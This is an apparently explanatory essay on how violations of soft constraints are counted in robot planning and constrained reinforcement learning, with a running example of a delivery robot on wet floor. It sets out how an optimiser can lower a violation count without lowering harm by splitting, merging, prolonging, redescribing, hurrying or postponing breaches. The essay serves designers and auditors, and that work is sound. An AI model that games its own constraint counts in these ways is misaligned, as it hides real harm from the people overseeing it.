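# What counts as one violation of a soft constraint

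## Soft constraints and what it takes to count their violations

In automated planning and machine learning, a soft constraint is a rule that a planner or a trained agent may break, but is penalized for breaking. A plan that breaks a hard constraint is rejected, however good it is otherwise. For a delivery robot in an office building, "do not hit people" would be a hard constraint and "keep off wet floor" would be a soft one, because a robot that never crossed wet floor would deliver nothing on some days.

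The penalty for breaking a soft constraint often depends on a count of violations. Someone decides what counts as one violation, and a program counts them and includes the total in a score it is designed to keep low. Different definitions of a violation can reverse the ranking of two plans. They also leave room for a program or a person to lower the count without reducing the harm.

### Planning when some rule has to give

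A planner is a program that searches for a way to reach a goal. It starts from a description of the world and of what each action requires and changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out and that achieves the goal. In *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) give the example of Claire, who is tired and hungry and whose goal is to be at home and fed. She can cook, order take-out or go to a restaurant, so many plans reach the goal. She also has preferences about where and what she eats, which the planner should respect where it can. The goal works as a hard constraint here, and the preferences work as soft ones.

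A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run. Planners for vehicles usually divide time into equal ticks. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) writes a vehicle's run as states x₀, x₁, …, x_K, where x_k is the state at time kΔt and Δt is the length of one tick. For the delivery robot, let Δt be one second, and let each state include the robot's position and whether the floor under it is wet. An episode is one complete run of a task, from start to reset. In each episode, the robot leaves the loading bay, makes its delivery and returns, and then its software resets. An optimiser is anything that chooses behaviour according to a score. Examples include a planner that compares routes, a learning algorithm that adjusts a robot's behaviour over many episodes, and a firm whose managers use a safety statistic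 to guide their decisions.

Why does a planner need a number at all, when it could simply check whether each rule holds? One of Claire's preferences is never to drive while it is snowing. Written as a logical formula, it is true or false of a whole trajectory. One short drive in the snow makes it false, and five more leave it exactly as false as before. Bienvenu and colleagues call preferences of this sort "all-or-nothing" and add a second sort that a plan can satisfy to a degree. Claire's alternatives get values between 0 and 1, with 0 as the ideal: take-out 0, cooking without leaving home 0.2, a restaurant 0.7, cooking that means going out first 0.9. (A degree need not be a count, incidentally. In their scheme the best alternative that a plan satisfies fixes the value, so if Claire prefers pizza to crêpes and eats both, she does no better and no worse than if she had eaten only the pizza.)

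The need to count violations is greater when every available plan breaks a rule. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) considers a car that must temporarily break a rule to reach its destination, such as a rule to stay in the right lane when an obstacle blocks it. A yes-or-no check rejects every route to the destination, so it cannot rank them. The method therefore builds a weighted automaton, a small state machine that computes a trajectory's "level of unsafety". It looks for the least unsafe trajectory that reaches the goal, and breaks ties by minimising an ordinary quantity such as length. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) similarly seeks a trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when none can satisfy the whole. LTL is linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules with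 words like "always" and "eventually".

Halder and colleagues work on the same problem with a broken-down vehicle in the lane and five candidate trajectories around or behind it. The trajectory that collides ranks worst because avoiding collisions has the highest priority. Another makes the most progress but never returns to its lane. The best makes similar progress and does return. Their ordering is lexicographic, meaning that the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule first and looks at the second rule only if they tie. This spares the designer from deciding how many seconds in the wrong lane equal one collision. The designer still has to choose how to measure violations, because the planner compares two numbers at each rank. Even a difference of one at the top rank decides the comparison, so an odd choice of unit there can override a large and real difference at a lower rank.

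The logic does not determine which number to use either. Halder and colleagues point out that planners using LTL need a separate measure of violation, because LTL returns only true or false. They use signal temporal logic, which has a measure, called robustness, of how far a trajectory satisfies or violates a rule. But they list many competing definitions of robustness, based on distance, time or both, and then add their own.

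### Two runs across a wet floor

A breach is conduct that departs from a constraint, however it is counted. A violation is one unit in the count of breaches. The counting unit is whatever adds one to that count, which can be a time step, an unbroken stretch of breach, an episode, an object or a rule. The size of a breach is how much the agent did wrong, for example duration times severity, and it does not depend on the counting unit.

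Suppose the robot has a soft constraint to keep off wet floor, and a planner produces two runs that deliver the same parcel at the same time.

In run A the robot crosses a puddle by the lift for five seconds, then a puddle by the kitchen for four, and on the way back it crosses the lift puddle again for three. It spends 12 one-second steps on wet floor, in three visits to two puddles. In run B the robot drives through one long puddle once, for 20 seconds.

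| Counting unit | Run A | Run B | Run with the lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step on wet floor | 12 | 20 | A |
| Visit to wet floor | 3 | 1 | B |
| Puddle entered | 2 | 1 | B |
| Episode with any wet floor in it | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Every figure in the table is correct, and the robot, the floor and the parcel are the same in every row. A planner that minimises wet time steps picks run A, one that minimises visits or puddles picks run B, and one that minimises bad episodes ranks the two runs equally.

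Which run is worse depends on why the building has the rule. If each second in water damages the robot's motor a little more, then the size of a violation is roughly the time spent in the water, and run B is worse by 20 to 12. If the concern is that somebody may slip on the wet track the robot leaves on dry tiles each time it rolls out of a puddle, then run A is worse, because it left three tracks and run B left one. The phrase "keep off wet floor" fits both reasons, so a programmer who writes the count without asking which one applies is still choosing between them.

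### Splitting, merging, prolonging and redescribing

With only two fixed runs to compare, a poor unit for counting violations just leads to a poor choice between them. But an optimiser that can generate new runs will find ones that score well under that unit. It can do this mainly through four manoeuvres.

Splitting means dividing one breach into several to lower the total penalty. Suppose the programmer forgives brief contact with water by counting only visits that last more than five seconds. Run B then has one violation. If the robot instead rolls onto a dry tile for a moment after every five seconds in the puddle, its 20 wet seconds become four five-second visits, and the count is zero.

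Merging, conversely, joins several breaches into one, which lowers the total penalty. Suppose each visit to a puddle now counts as one violation, however long it lasts. The robot has to cross a puddle to reach a desk, wait ten seconds for a signature, and cross back. Each crossing takes four seconds. If the robot waits on the dry floor by the desk, it makes two visits and spends eight seconds in the water. If it stops just short of the desk and waits in the puddle, it makes only one visit but spends 18 seconds in the water.

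Under the same per-visit count, the robot can also prolong a breach that has already been counted without adding another violation. Suppose it enters a long puddle that it could cross in four seconds, but instead drives along its length for 20 because that route to the lift is slightly quicker. The 20 seconds count as one violation, just as the four-second crossing would.

Redescribing changes labels, groupings or categories so that the same conduct counts for less. Suppose each puddle counts once, and the robot can load its floor map at fine or coarse resolution. On the coarse map, the two puddles of run A appear as one wet area. If the robot loads that map, the count drops from two to one, even though the robot takes the same path.

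A search procedure that tries many routes and keeps the one with the lowest score will find the five-second hops without any intention to cheat or any representation of the rule's purpose. A change of pattern is an exploit when it lowers the count without reducing the size of the breach. But if the motor dries out on each dry tile and is damaged less as a result, splitting the crossing has done some good, and the designer should want a lower penalty.

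### What the number belongs to

One run can have the numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 all at once because each number belongs to a different concept. The German logician Gottlob Frege made the general point in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884). Someone who is handed a pile of playing cards and asked for its number cannot answer until they know whether to count cards, complete packs or honour cards. One pair of boots may be the same visible thing as two boots. Likewise, Frege writes, one can truthfully call the same sight a clump of trees or five trees, and another sight four companies or 500 men. Only the naming changes, which is a sign that one concept has replaced another. Frege concludes that a statement of number is a statement about a concept. The number three belongs to "visit to wet floor in run A" and the number two to "puddle entered in run A", so the two do not conflict.

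A count can be objective even though people choose the unit. Frege quotes the philosopher George Berkeley, for whom number was "entirely the creature of the mind", and disagrees. People choose which stretch of water to call the North Sea, but that does not make the sea less objective, and a botanist who reports how many petals a flower has is stating a fact as much as one who reports their colour. Someone auditing a violation count can therefore dispute the unit on grounds of what the rule is for, but once the unit is fixed, the count is right or wrong.

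Two more of Frege's examples apply here. The number of citizens of the German Empire changes from year to year because the concept leaves the date open, and adding "at the start of 1883, Berlin time" fixes the number. "Visits to wet floor" also needs a qualifier, such as "in one episode" or "in the month of May". In the second example, an astronomer says that Venus has 0 moons. The statement is about the concept "moon of Venus", since there is no moon for it to be about, and it means that nothing falls under that concept. Likewise, zero violations means only that nothing fell under the concept being counted, which is how the robot that hopped through the puddle in five-second visits had zero violations despite 20 seconds of breach.

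Frege also explains why some concepts can't be used for counting. Something red can be divided in any number of ways and its parts are still red, so no finite number belongs to the concept "red". To be a unit, a concept has to mark off definitely what falls under it and not allow arbitrary division. "Syllable of a word" meets this condition because part of a syllable is not another syllable, but "wet floor" does not, since half of a wet patch is still wet floor.

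### States and events

Time spent on wet floor also has no natural units, because half of the time a robot spends there is itself time spent on wet floor. Philosophers of language treat this as a difference between kinds of verb. In 1957 Zeno Vendler separated states, such as knowing something, and activities, such as pushing a cart, from verbs with a built-in end, such as running a mile or reaching a summit. In *Events, processes, and states*, Mourelatos (1978) recast the difference in terms of counting, with events as the happenings that are inherently countable. His test is grammatical. "Mary capsized the boat" amounts to "there was at least one capsizing of the boat by Mary", and one can add "twice" or "three times".

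Running a red light can be counted. A car that crosses the line while the light is red has run the light once, and no part of the crossing is a smaller running of a red light. Being on wet floor is a state and cannot be counted, at least not in the same way. We can say that the robot was on wet floor three times, but then we are counting occasions on which the state held, and to do that we must already know where each occasion begins and ends. Mourelatos allows for such counts by distinguishing a happening from the occasion associated with it.

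A designer can replace the state with a related event, such as the robot rolling from dry floor onto wet, and count those entries. Run A has three. But the count is the same whether a visit lasts one second or 20, which is why prolonging a visit added no penalty. The broken-down vehicle raises the same problem. Driving out of one's lane is a state, and a trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns has left its lane once, as has one that passes and stays out. The two differ in time spent out of the lane but not in number of departures. A rule about a state doesn't supply a unit for counting violations, so the designer has to choose one, and the most convenient is the clock tick on which the planner already runs.

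## Counting by time step or by duration

A planner that penalizes every time step spent in violation must be able to continue after the first one. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) shows one way to do this, using a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has up to four weighted soft constraints, which the paper calls norms. Keeping all rooms clean at all times has weight 1, not talking to people while they are speaking has weight 5, avoiding damage to itself has weight 200, and not injuring people or letting them be injured has weight 40,000.

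### Suspending a norm one step at a time

The planner translates each norm into an automaton, which reads the state of the world at every step and tracks whether the norm can still hold. For "all rooms are always clean", the automaton needs only two states, intact and broken. It stays intact until the first step with a dirty room, which breaks it permanently, just as one drive in the snow broke Claire's preference. From then on, the norm would give the planner no basis for ranking a robot that cleans above one that doesn't.

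Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by giving the agent an extra choice. At each step it picks an ordinary action, such as moving or vacuuming, and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If the agent keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If the agent suspends it, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight w.

A norm's violation cost is w times the sum of γᵗ over the steps t at which the agent suspended it. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 (0.99 in the tests), so later suspensions add less. The planner first maximizes the probability of satisfying the norms outside the suspended steps, then minimizes the expected violation cost. During the run, the agent also reconsiders which past steps to treat as suspended, and it uses the choice with the lowest violation cost that still leaves it a way to satisfy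 its norms.

In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but evaporates in three time steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm for those three steps, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Vacuuming would incur a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans that up.

In another test, the person keeps making messes and the robot has a limited battery. If the battery ran out, the robot would have to suspend the cleaning norm forever, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Going to the charger occasionally incurs a smaller penalty, so the robot does that.

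The counting unit here is the time step, so the robot can't prolong a breach for free.

### Changing the length of a step

Suppose that one step in this simulation is one second, and an engineer moves the planner to a robot with half-second steps without changing w or γ. The puddle takes just as long to dry, but the wait is now six steps instead of three, and its total penalty is (1 − 0.99⁶)/(1 − 0.99), or about 5.85. A breach that falls on a single step, such as the damage from vacuuming the puddle, still has a penalty of 200. That damage is now equivalent to about 34 waits, down from about 67.

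The robot still waits, since 5.85 is far below 200. But changing the step length changes the relative weight of the two norms, even though the engineer has edited neither, and this can change the decision when the penalties are closer. Suppose the robot could prevent three seconds of dirt on the floor by interrupting the person once, at a penalty of 5. With one-second steps, the penalty for waiting is 2.97, so the robot waits. With half-second steps, it is 5.85, so the robot interrupts.

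To avoid this, the engineer can charge by the second. Each half-second step then costs half of w, and γ becomes the square root of 0.99, about 0.995, so that the discount is still 1% per second. The three-second wait now costs 2.96, almost the same as before. (Other per-step numbers need converting too. The simulated person changes rooms with probability 0.125 per step, and if the engineer kept that figure, the person would wander about twice as often.)

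| Scoring formula | Floor dirty for 3 seconds | Floor dirty for ever | Robot damaged once, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one-second steps, γ = 0.99 | 2.97 | 100 | 200 |
| Discounted, half-second steps, γ = 0.99 | 5.85 | 100 | 200 |
| Discounted, half-second steps, cleaning weight and γ converted | 2.96 | 99.7 | 200 |
| Long-run average per step, no discount | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Discounting and delay

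In every discounted row of the table, leaving the floor dirty forever carries a smaller total penalty than damaging the robot once. This determines what the robot does in one of the tests, where there is broken glass on the floor and the robot can warn a person who may be on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, and the call is still going on with probability 0.8. Warning the person and then leaving the glass carries a penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 for the interruption plus 100 for the permanent mess, or 103.96 in total. The penalty for vacuuming the glass is 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

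Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced γ to keep the violation costs of endless runs finite, but it also determines how large the violation cost of a permanent mess is. With γ at 0.999, that violation cost would be 1,000, so the robot would vacuum the glass.

Discounting can also reward delay. Suppose that a mess is harmless to people and that cleaning it up damages the robot once. If the robot puts the job off by one step, it incurs a penalty of 1 for another step of dirty floor, but the penalty for the damage falls by 2 (1% of 200). Waiting therefore lowers the total penalty, and the same is true at every later step. Doing the job after n steps gives a total penalty of 100 + 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which keeps falling as n grows, so the robot never does it.

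Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether an agent should discount the wrongness of future violations. They consider two alternatives and are not satisfied with either. One is to plan only up to a fixed horizon, which they expect to be just as short-sighted as discounting. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, for example, the planner looks 15 steps ahead, so its current calculation leaves out a breach on the sixteenth step.

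The other alternative is the average cost per step over an endless run, under which temporary breaches don't matter, as the last row of the table shows. An advantage is that the robot would clean up the glass, since a single act of damage averages out to zero and a permanent mess does not. But a single injury to a person, even at weight 40,000, also averages out to zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a hybrid might work and leave it to future research.

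### Deleting the part that breaks the rule

When the agent suspends a norm, the automaton behaves as if that step had never happened. The same idea lies behind the level of unsafety that the earlier driving planners minimise. Take a trajectory and a rule, and delete elements of the trajectory until what remains obeys the rule. Usually many different deletions would do. The level of unsafety is the total weight of the lightest one:

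λ(trajectory) = the minimum, over all sets I of elements whose deletion leaves a trajectory that obeys the rule, of the summed weights of the elements in I.

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, compare several versions of it. In one from 2013, Jana Tumova and colleagues count the deleted states. For the delivery robot and its wet floor, the smallest deletion removes exactly the wet states, so run A scores 12 and run B scores 20. If the planner records the same runs every half second, they score 24 and 40, so this score also depends on the length of the time step.

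Reyes Castro, Tumova and colleagues, in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, multiply the weight of each deleted element by its duration. If Run A is recorded every half second, it has 24 wet states of half a second each, and its level is again 12. Splitting a state in half gives two deletions, each with half the weight, so the total stays the same however finely the planner divides time.

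Counting by duration matters more for their planner than for most, because it has no regular time step. It picks possible positions for the car at random and joins nearby ones by moves of different lengths. If it only counted states, a route through a forbidden area would get a low score whenever few of the random positions fell there, and the planner, which looks for the lowest score, would favour that route. The method also requires that the facts the rules refer to, such as which lane the car is in, change at most once during a move. Otherwise a single move could start on dry floor, cross a whole puddle and end on dry floor, and the wet part would not appear in the record.

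### Time for states, a count for transitions

Duration suits rules about states, but it gives odd results for a rule such as "do not cross the centre line". Suppose a car drives in the right lane for d₀ seconds, crosses the line, and drives in the left lane for d₁ seconds. Deleting either stretch removes the crossing, so the level of unsafety is the smaller of d₀ and d₁. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2020), an earlier paper by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, objects that one lane change should count as 1.

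The problem gets worse with several crossings. Suppose a car spends 30 seconds in the right lane, four in the left and 40 in the right again. It crosses the line twice, and deleting the four seconds in the left lane removes both crossings, so its level is 4. If it stays in the left lane for 20 seconds instead, it still crosses twice, but its level is 20. A rule against crossing is presumably meant to stop cars weaving in and out, yet under this measure the quickest weaving gets the lowest level.

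The 2020 paper avoids the problem by restricting the rules and then treating two kinds of breach differently. Each rule must have the form "always P", where P refers only to the present state and the next one. It must also be stutter-invariant, meaning that repeating an element of the trajectory, or removing a repetition, never changes whether the trajectory obeys the rule. "Never be on wet floor" meets this condition, but "never be on wet floor for two steps in a row" doesn't, because a robot that spends one second in a puddle obeys it with one-second steps and breaks it with half-second steps.

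Stutter-invariance protects only the yes-or-no verdict. A plain count of wet states doubles when every state appears twice, even though "never be on wet floor" is just as false as before. The measure of violation needs its own protection, and the paper provides it with a test that the planner applies to each pair of successive states:

- If the pair obeys the rule, the charge is 0.
- If the pair breaks the rule and no other next state would have put it right, the fault lies in being in the first state, and the charge is the time the move takes.
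- If the pair breaks the rule but a different next state would have been acceptable, the fault lies in the transition, and the charge is 1.

A robot on wet floor violates the constraint wherever it moves next, so its penalty depends on how long it stays there. A car about to cross the line could stay in its lane instead, so crossing adds a penalty of 1. Neither penalty depends on the step length. If the planner records the trajectory twice as often, each wet stretch has twice as many moves, each half as long, and the line crossing is still one transition. The test matches the distinction between states and events, and a program can apply it using the formula alone.

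Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report that the restricted class of rules can still express all the rules enforced in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless cars. But an auditor should check what the program uses as the "time" of a move. The researchers note that this weight typically represents time or distance. If it is distance, a robot parked in a puddle incurs no penalty.

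### How many seconds is one crossing worth?

Adding seconds to crossings requires a conversion rate between them, and a driving experiment shows how much can depend on that rate. Reyes Castro and colleagues had a simulated car pass two obstacles in its lane. At first, the car only had to keep off the pavement and avoid driving in the wrong direction. It passed the first obstacle, returned to the right lane, and pulled out again for the second. Its level of unsafety was 46.4, all from time spent driving in the wrong direction.

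Then they added a rule against crossing a dotted centre line, to stop the car from returning to its lane for only a moment. Each crossing had a weight of 10, regardless of how long it took. The car now stayed in the wrong lane between the two obstacles, as they intended. This path scored 84.1, and the old one would have scored 87.4.

The margin is small, though. The old path's score went up by 41 points, about what four crossings would add. If the new path crosses twice, about 64 of its 84.1 points are for time in the wrong lane. Suppose someone halves the unit of time but leaves the weight at 10. The time part of each score doubles while the crossings add the same amount as before, so the old path scores about 134 and the new one about 148. The planner would then go back to the old path, changing lanes between the obstacles, because it has the lower score.

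Weighting by duration removes the dependence on how often the planner samples the trajectory, but the designer still has to decide how much time in the wrong lane is as bad as one crossing. The figure of 10 means that ten units of time in the wrong lane count as much as one crossing, so it is meaningful only if the unit is given.

A designer can also ignore duration for the most important rules. Halder and colleagues use twelve rules, score the top two only as met or broken, and grade the other ten in intervals. A good reason not to grade the top rules too finely is that, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn, a car rewarded for satisfying "avoid collisions" by the widest possible margin may leave the road to get further away from other vehicles. But with a yes-or-no score, once the car can't avoid breaking a top rule within its planning horizon, its score on that rule doesn't reward it for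 keeping the breach short.

### Costs per step in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate cost, on which the designer sets a limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed this as the standard approach to safety in training and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing it. In Safety Gym, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding things such as hazards (dangerous areas on the ground), vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins.

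By default, the cost at each step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a robot that spends ten steps in a hazard commits ten violations. As with the vacuum cleaner, halving the step length doubles the count for the same behavior. If the designer halves the step length without changing the limit, the robot may spend only half as much time in hazards.

Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends using only yes-or-no costs of this kind, because they make constraints easier to specify. The average of a series of zeros and ones is the fraction of steps spent in breach, so a designer can set a limit such as "no more than 1% of the time".

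Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, along with an overall cost that can be either the sum of these or a single 1 if any of them is above zero. Ray and colleagues use the single 1, "regardless of source", in their benchmark experiments, so standing in a hazard and touching a vase in the same step counts as one violation.

ALF, a separate software library that connects to Safety Gym, describes the overall cost as a sum in a code comment. It also lists separate costs for vase contact, displacement and velocity. If these are summed, one bump could count as several violations in a single time step.

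The *BaseTask* documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, describes a setting, on by default, under which "all costs are either 1 or 0 for a given step". This seems to include the total cost, but it might cover only the separate costs that are added to make the total. A user can check by placing the robot in a hazard and against a vase at the same time and seeing whether the total for that step is 1 or 2.

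If a time step with several breaches counts as 1 violation, an agent can lower its count by committing breaches at the same time. Suppose it has to spend five steps in a hazard and five steps pushing against a vase. Doing one after the other counts as 10 violations, and doing both at once counts as 5.

### Hurrying through a hazard

A cost per step also rewards speed. If the delivery robot drives through ten metres of water at half a metre per second, it has 20 violations, and at one metre per second it has ten. Where the harm comes from time in the water, the faster crossing really is better. But if the robot splashes or skids more at higher speed, it has halved the count and may have done more harm. Splitting gains it nothing, at least, because 20 wet seconds are 20 wet seconds whether they come in one stretch or four. (In the driving experiment with two obstacles the question doesn't arise,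 because the simulated car always travels at the same speed.)

A separate cost on speed may discourage hurrying, depending on its form. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the cost in its velocity constraint as the magnitude of the agent's velocity. Speed added up over time is distance, so this cost comes to the same total for a crossing of twenty steps at 0.5 as for one of ten steps at 1, which is 10 in both cases. The fast crossing therefore still has the lower total once the hazard cost is included. If the designer uses the square of the speed instead, the slow crossing costs 5 and the fast one costs 10. When each hazard step costs 0.5, this difference exactly cancels the hazard cost the robot saves by crossing in fewer steps.

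### Three kinds of budget

The limit on the total cost can take several forms, and each leaves the agent a different way to save.

Ray and colleagues use a cumulative budget. They add up the costs of each episode without discounting, and the average total over many episodes must not exceed a limit d. The agent therefore gains nothing by postponing a breach within an episode, but it also has no reason to reduce its average total below d. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think that lowering the cost past some point no longer makes a system usefully safer. That is plausible if someone chose d with the harm in mind, but much less so if they chose it for a different step length.

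The limit applies to an average over episodes, so the agent may also distribute its violations very unevenly. For example, nine episodes with no violations and one with 100 average 10 per episode, which meets a limit of 10. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions from other researchers, which limit the probability of a high total or the average over the worst cases.

Ji and colleagues instead define the budget as a discounted sum over an infinite run, which gives the agent a reason to postpone violations. With γ at 0.99, one step in a hazard at the start adds 1 to the total, while entering the hazard at step 500 and staying there forever adds 0.66. The discounted total of a yes-or-no cost also can't exceed 100 at this γ, so a limit of 100 would forbid nothing, though it might be strict for an undiscounted episode of several thousand steps. A limit from one benchmark therefore can't simply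 be carried over to the other.

When cost is averaged over steps, adding harmless steps lowers the average. A robot that spends 12 of 120 steps on a wet floor has an average of 0.1, but if it then stands on a dry floor for another 120 steps, its average falls to 0.05. This can't happen when every episode has the same length, because the average is then the total divided by a constant.

Ray and colleagues use an average to measure safety over the whole of training, but not as the agent's constraint. They argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that using a rate allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They concede that a much longer run could "average away" bad behaviour early in training, and that a run with wild swings can have the same rate as a steady one.

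Their results show how much two reasonable measures can differ. They compared agents that ignored costs with agents trained by a method that adjusts the penalty during training. Averaged over 18 environments, one such agent exceeded its budget at the end of training by 2.6% as much as the corresponding agent that ignored costs, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of the other agent's. Someone who looked only at the excess would think that the unsafe behaviour had almost disappeared. The rate also includes everything the agent did while learning and the violations that its budget allowed.

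Hurrying, merging and postponing follow here from how the scores are calculated, but whether a given agent learns them depends on its task and training. Low and Kumar (2025) argue in *TraCeS* that cost functions and budgets are hard to specify because the designer would have to anticipate every kind of unsafe behaviour. Instead of writing the cost by hand, they train a model on a small number of safety labels to estimate how much each step contributes to making a trajectory unsafe. Such a model could in principle assign a higher cost to a reckless dash through a hazard than to a slow crossing, if the people labelling the data judge the dash to be worse.

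A fixed cost per step also can't distinguish one long violation from several short ones, whatever the budget. A robot that leans against a vase for ten steps and a robot that knocks into it ten separate times, for one step each, both have ten violations. To tell them apart, the program has to recognise when one contact ends and another begins.

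## Deciding when one violation ends and the next begins

A designer who counts at most one violation per episode doesn't have to recognise where one contact ends. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, made this change to the kind of planner that controlled the vacuum-cleaning robot. Instead of adding a penalty for every suspended step, the new planner applies a single penalty to the whole run if the agent broke the rule at all.

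### One charge for the whole run

In one example, a robot goes shopping for its owner. It can pick up an object, put it down, buy it or leave the store. Its goal is to leave with the object, but a higher-priority rule forbids leaving with anything it hasn't bought. If the robot can't afford the object, it leaves empty-handed.

The planner gives every rule a satisfaction level. For a prohibition, the level is 0 as long as the run could still turn out to obey the rule, and −1 once no continuation could. The reward at each step is the change in that level:

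reward for a step = level after the step − level before it.

Each reward is the change in level, so when the planner adds the rewards over a run, the total is the last level minus the first. Under the delivery robot's rule against wet floors, the level drops from 0 to −1 on the first wet second, giving a reward of −1. The level then stays at −1, so every later wet second has a reward of 0. Run A, with 12 wet seconds, and run B, with 20, both total −1.

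This loses nothing in the shop, because the run ends when the robot leaves and so it can't shoplift twice. The paper's purpose also requires little more than a yes or no, since its program answers questions such as "why did you not take the object?" by showing which rules the alternative would have broken. The program looks for the smallest set of facts sufficient to prove a breach. For run A, a single wet second is sufficient, so the other eleven would not appear in the explanation.

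In longer tasks, a single penalty for the whole task can encourage repeated breaches. Suppose the delivery robot has three puddles on its way, each of which it can avoid by a detour of four seconds. Breaking the rule adds a penalty of 10, however many puddles the robot crosses, and each second of travel adds 1. Avoiding all three puddles adds 12 for the detours. Driving through one adds 10 plus 8 for the two remaining detours, or 18. Driving through all three adds only 10, so the robot does that, whereas a penalty of 10 per puddle would have kept it dry. If the floor by the loading bay is flooded and no route avoids it, every plan incurs the same penalty of 10, so the robot will cross any later puddle to save a second.

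Sometimes only the first violation does much harm. Opening the door contaminates a sterile room, and opening it again before anyone has cleaned the room does little further damage. But with wet floor, it is hard to think of a reason for the rule that would make only the first puddle matter.

Work on monitoring also often treats violation as all-or-nothing. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) defines a norm as the set of acceptable runs, and any run outside that set is a violation. A run therefore counts as at most one violation of a norm, even if it breaks the norm at every second step forever, as in one of the paper's examples.

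A count of bad episodes also depends on where each episode ends. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 deliveries and crosses wet floor on ten of them. If its software resets after every delivery, ten of 100 episodes are bad. If it resets after every tenth delivery, the same driving produces ten episodes, of which between one and ten are bad. A manager who reports the number of bad episodes can't look worse with longer episodes and may look better, but one who reports the percentage could look much worse, because it rises from 10% to 100% if the breaches are spread evenly.

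### Getting out of the failed state

To count a second violation, a program needs a rule for what happens after the first. A safety automaton, the usual formal translation of "something bad never happens", has no such rule. Like the automaton for clean rooms, which failed permanently at the first dirty step, it cannot return from a failed state to an intact one, so a second puddle does not change its output.

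Bloem, Greimel and colleagues encountered this problem in *Synthesizing Robust Systems* while working on synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from a specification. These specifications usually have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system keeps its guarantees". Their example is a controller that shares a resource between two clients. The assumption is that the clients never send requests at the same moment. The guarantees are that the controller grants each request in the next step and never grants both clients the resource at once.

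Suppose the clients mistakenly send requests at the same time once. The assumption is now false for the whole run, so the controller satisfies the specification whatever it does from then on. In one controller that a synthesis tool produced, endless requests from the second client can go wrongly unanswered after a single such mistake. *Specification-Centered Robustness* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues), a later summary of the work, reports that synthesis tools produced several systems with a "sulk state", which they enter at the environment's first mistake and never leave.

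They fix this by counting mistakes by both the controller and its environment. They replace the verdict with an error function that gives each run a whole number or infinity, with 0 for a run that obeys the rule. The number must never fall as the run goes on. An average per step fails this condition because harmless steps lower it. They then prefer the controller with the fewest errors per environment error. The controller above makes infinitely many errors for one mistake by the clients, so it ranks worst of the three they compare.

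To get the number, they give the automaton extra transitions, each with a cost, that lead out of the breach. The user has to choose where these transitions go. The two natural choices, as Bloem and colleagues describe them, are these:

- With a reset, the automaton returns to its initial state, as if the run were starting afresh.
- With a skip, the automaton stays in the state it was in, as if the offending step had not occurred.

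The choice changes the count even in a small example. A client sends one request in step 1, another in step 2, and none after that, and the controller never grants anything. After step 1 the automaton is waiting for a grant. None comes in step 2, which adds 1 to the count. With a reset, the automaton returns to its start state and stops waiting, so the request from step 2 is no longer tracked and the total is 1. In the alternative version, which mixes reset and skip, the automaton keeps waiting if a new request arrived in the same step as the violation. Step 3 then adds another 1, and the total of 2 equals the number of unanswered requests.

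The gap grows with the length of the breach. If the client sends ten consecutive requests and gets no answer, the version with the reset alternates between recording a missed grant and registering a new request, so it counts five violations. The mixed version counts ten. An auditor who saw only the total of five could not tell that the controller had ignored every request.

For a rule about a state, such as a wet floor, reset and skip give the same count, because the automaton has only one state to go back to or stay in. Each wet time step counts as one violation, just as in the count by time step. Bloem and colleagues count this way in a small example where a signal must always be on. If the signal is on, off, off, on, off, they count three faults.

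Counting occurrences takes one more state. The automaton adds 1 to the count when it moves from "dry" to "wet", and adds nothing while it stays in "wet" or when it returns to "dry" as the robot leaves the water. The signal that was on, off, off, on, off then has two faults, and run A has three, one for each visit. If the designer deletes the transition from "wet" back to "dry", every run has at most one fault, as with the binary cost. Nearly the same small automaton can therefore count by step, occurrence or episode, so someone auditing such a count should first check the transitions out of the violating state.

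### Does an obligation survive its violation?

Prohibitions are the easy case because the violation occurs when the agent does the forbidden thing. Bloem and colleagues point out that nobody can detect in any finite time that an agent has violated a duty to do something eventually, since the agent might still comply later. For these requirements, they give up on recovery and count how many separate requirements the system fails. In practice, people set deadlines, and then someone has to decide how missing a deadline affects the duty.

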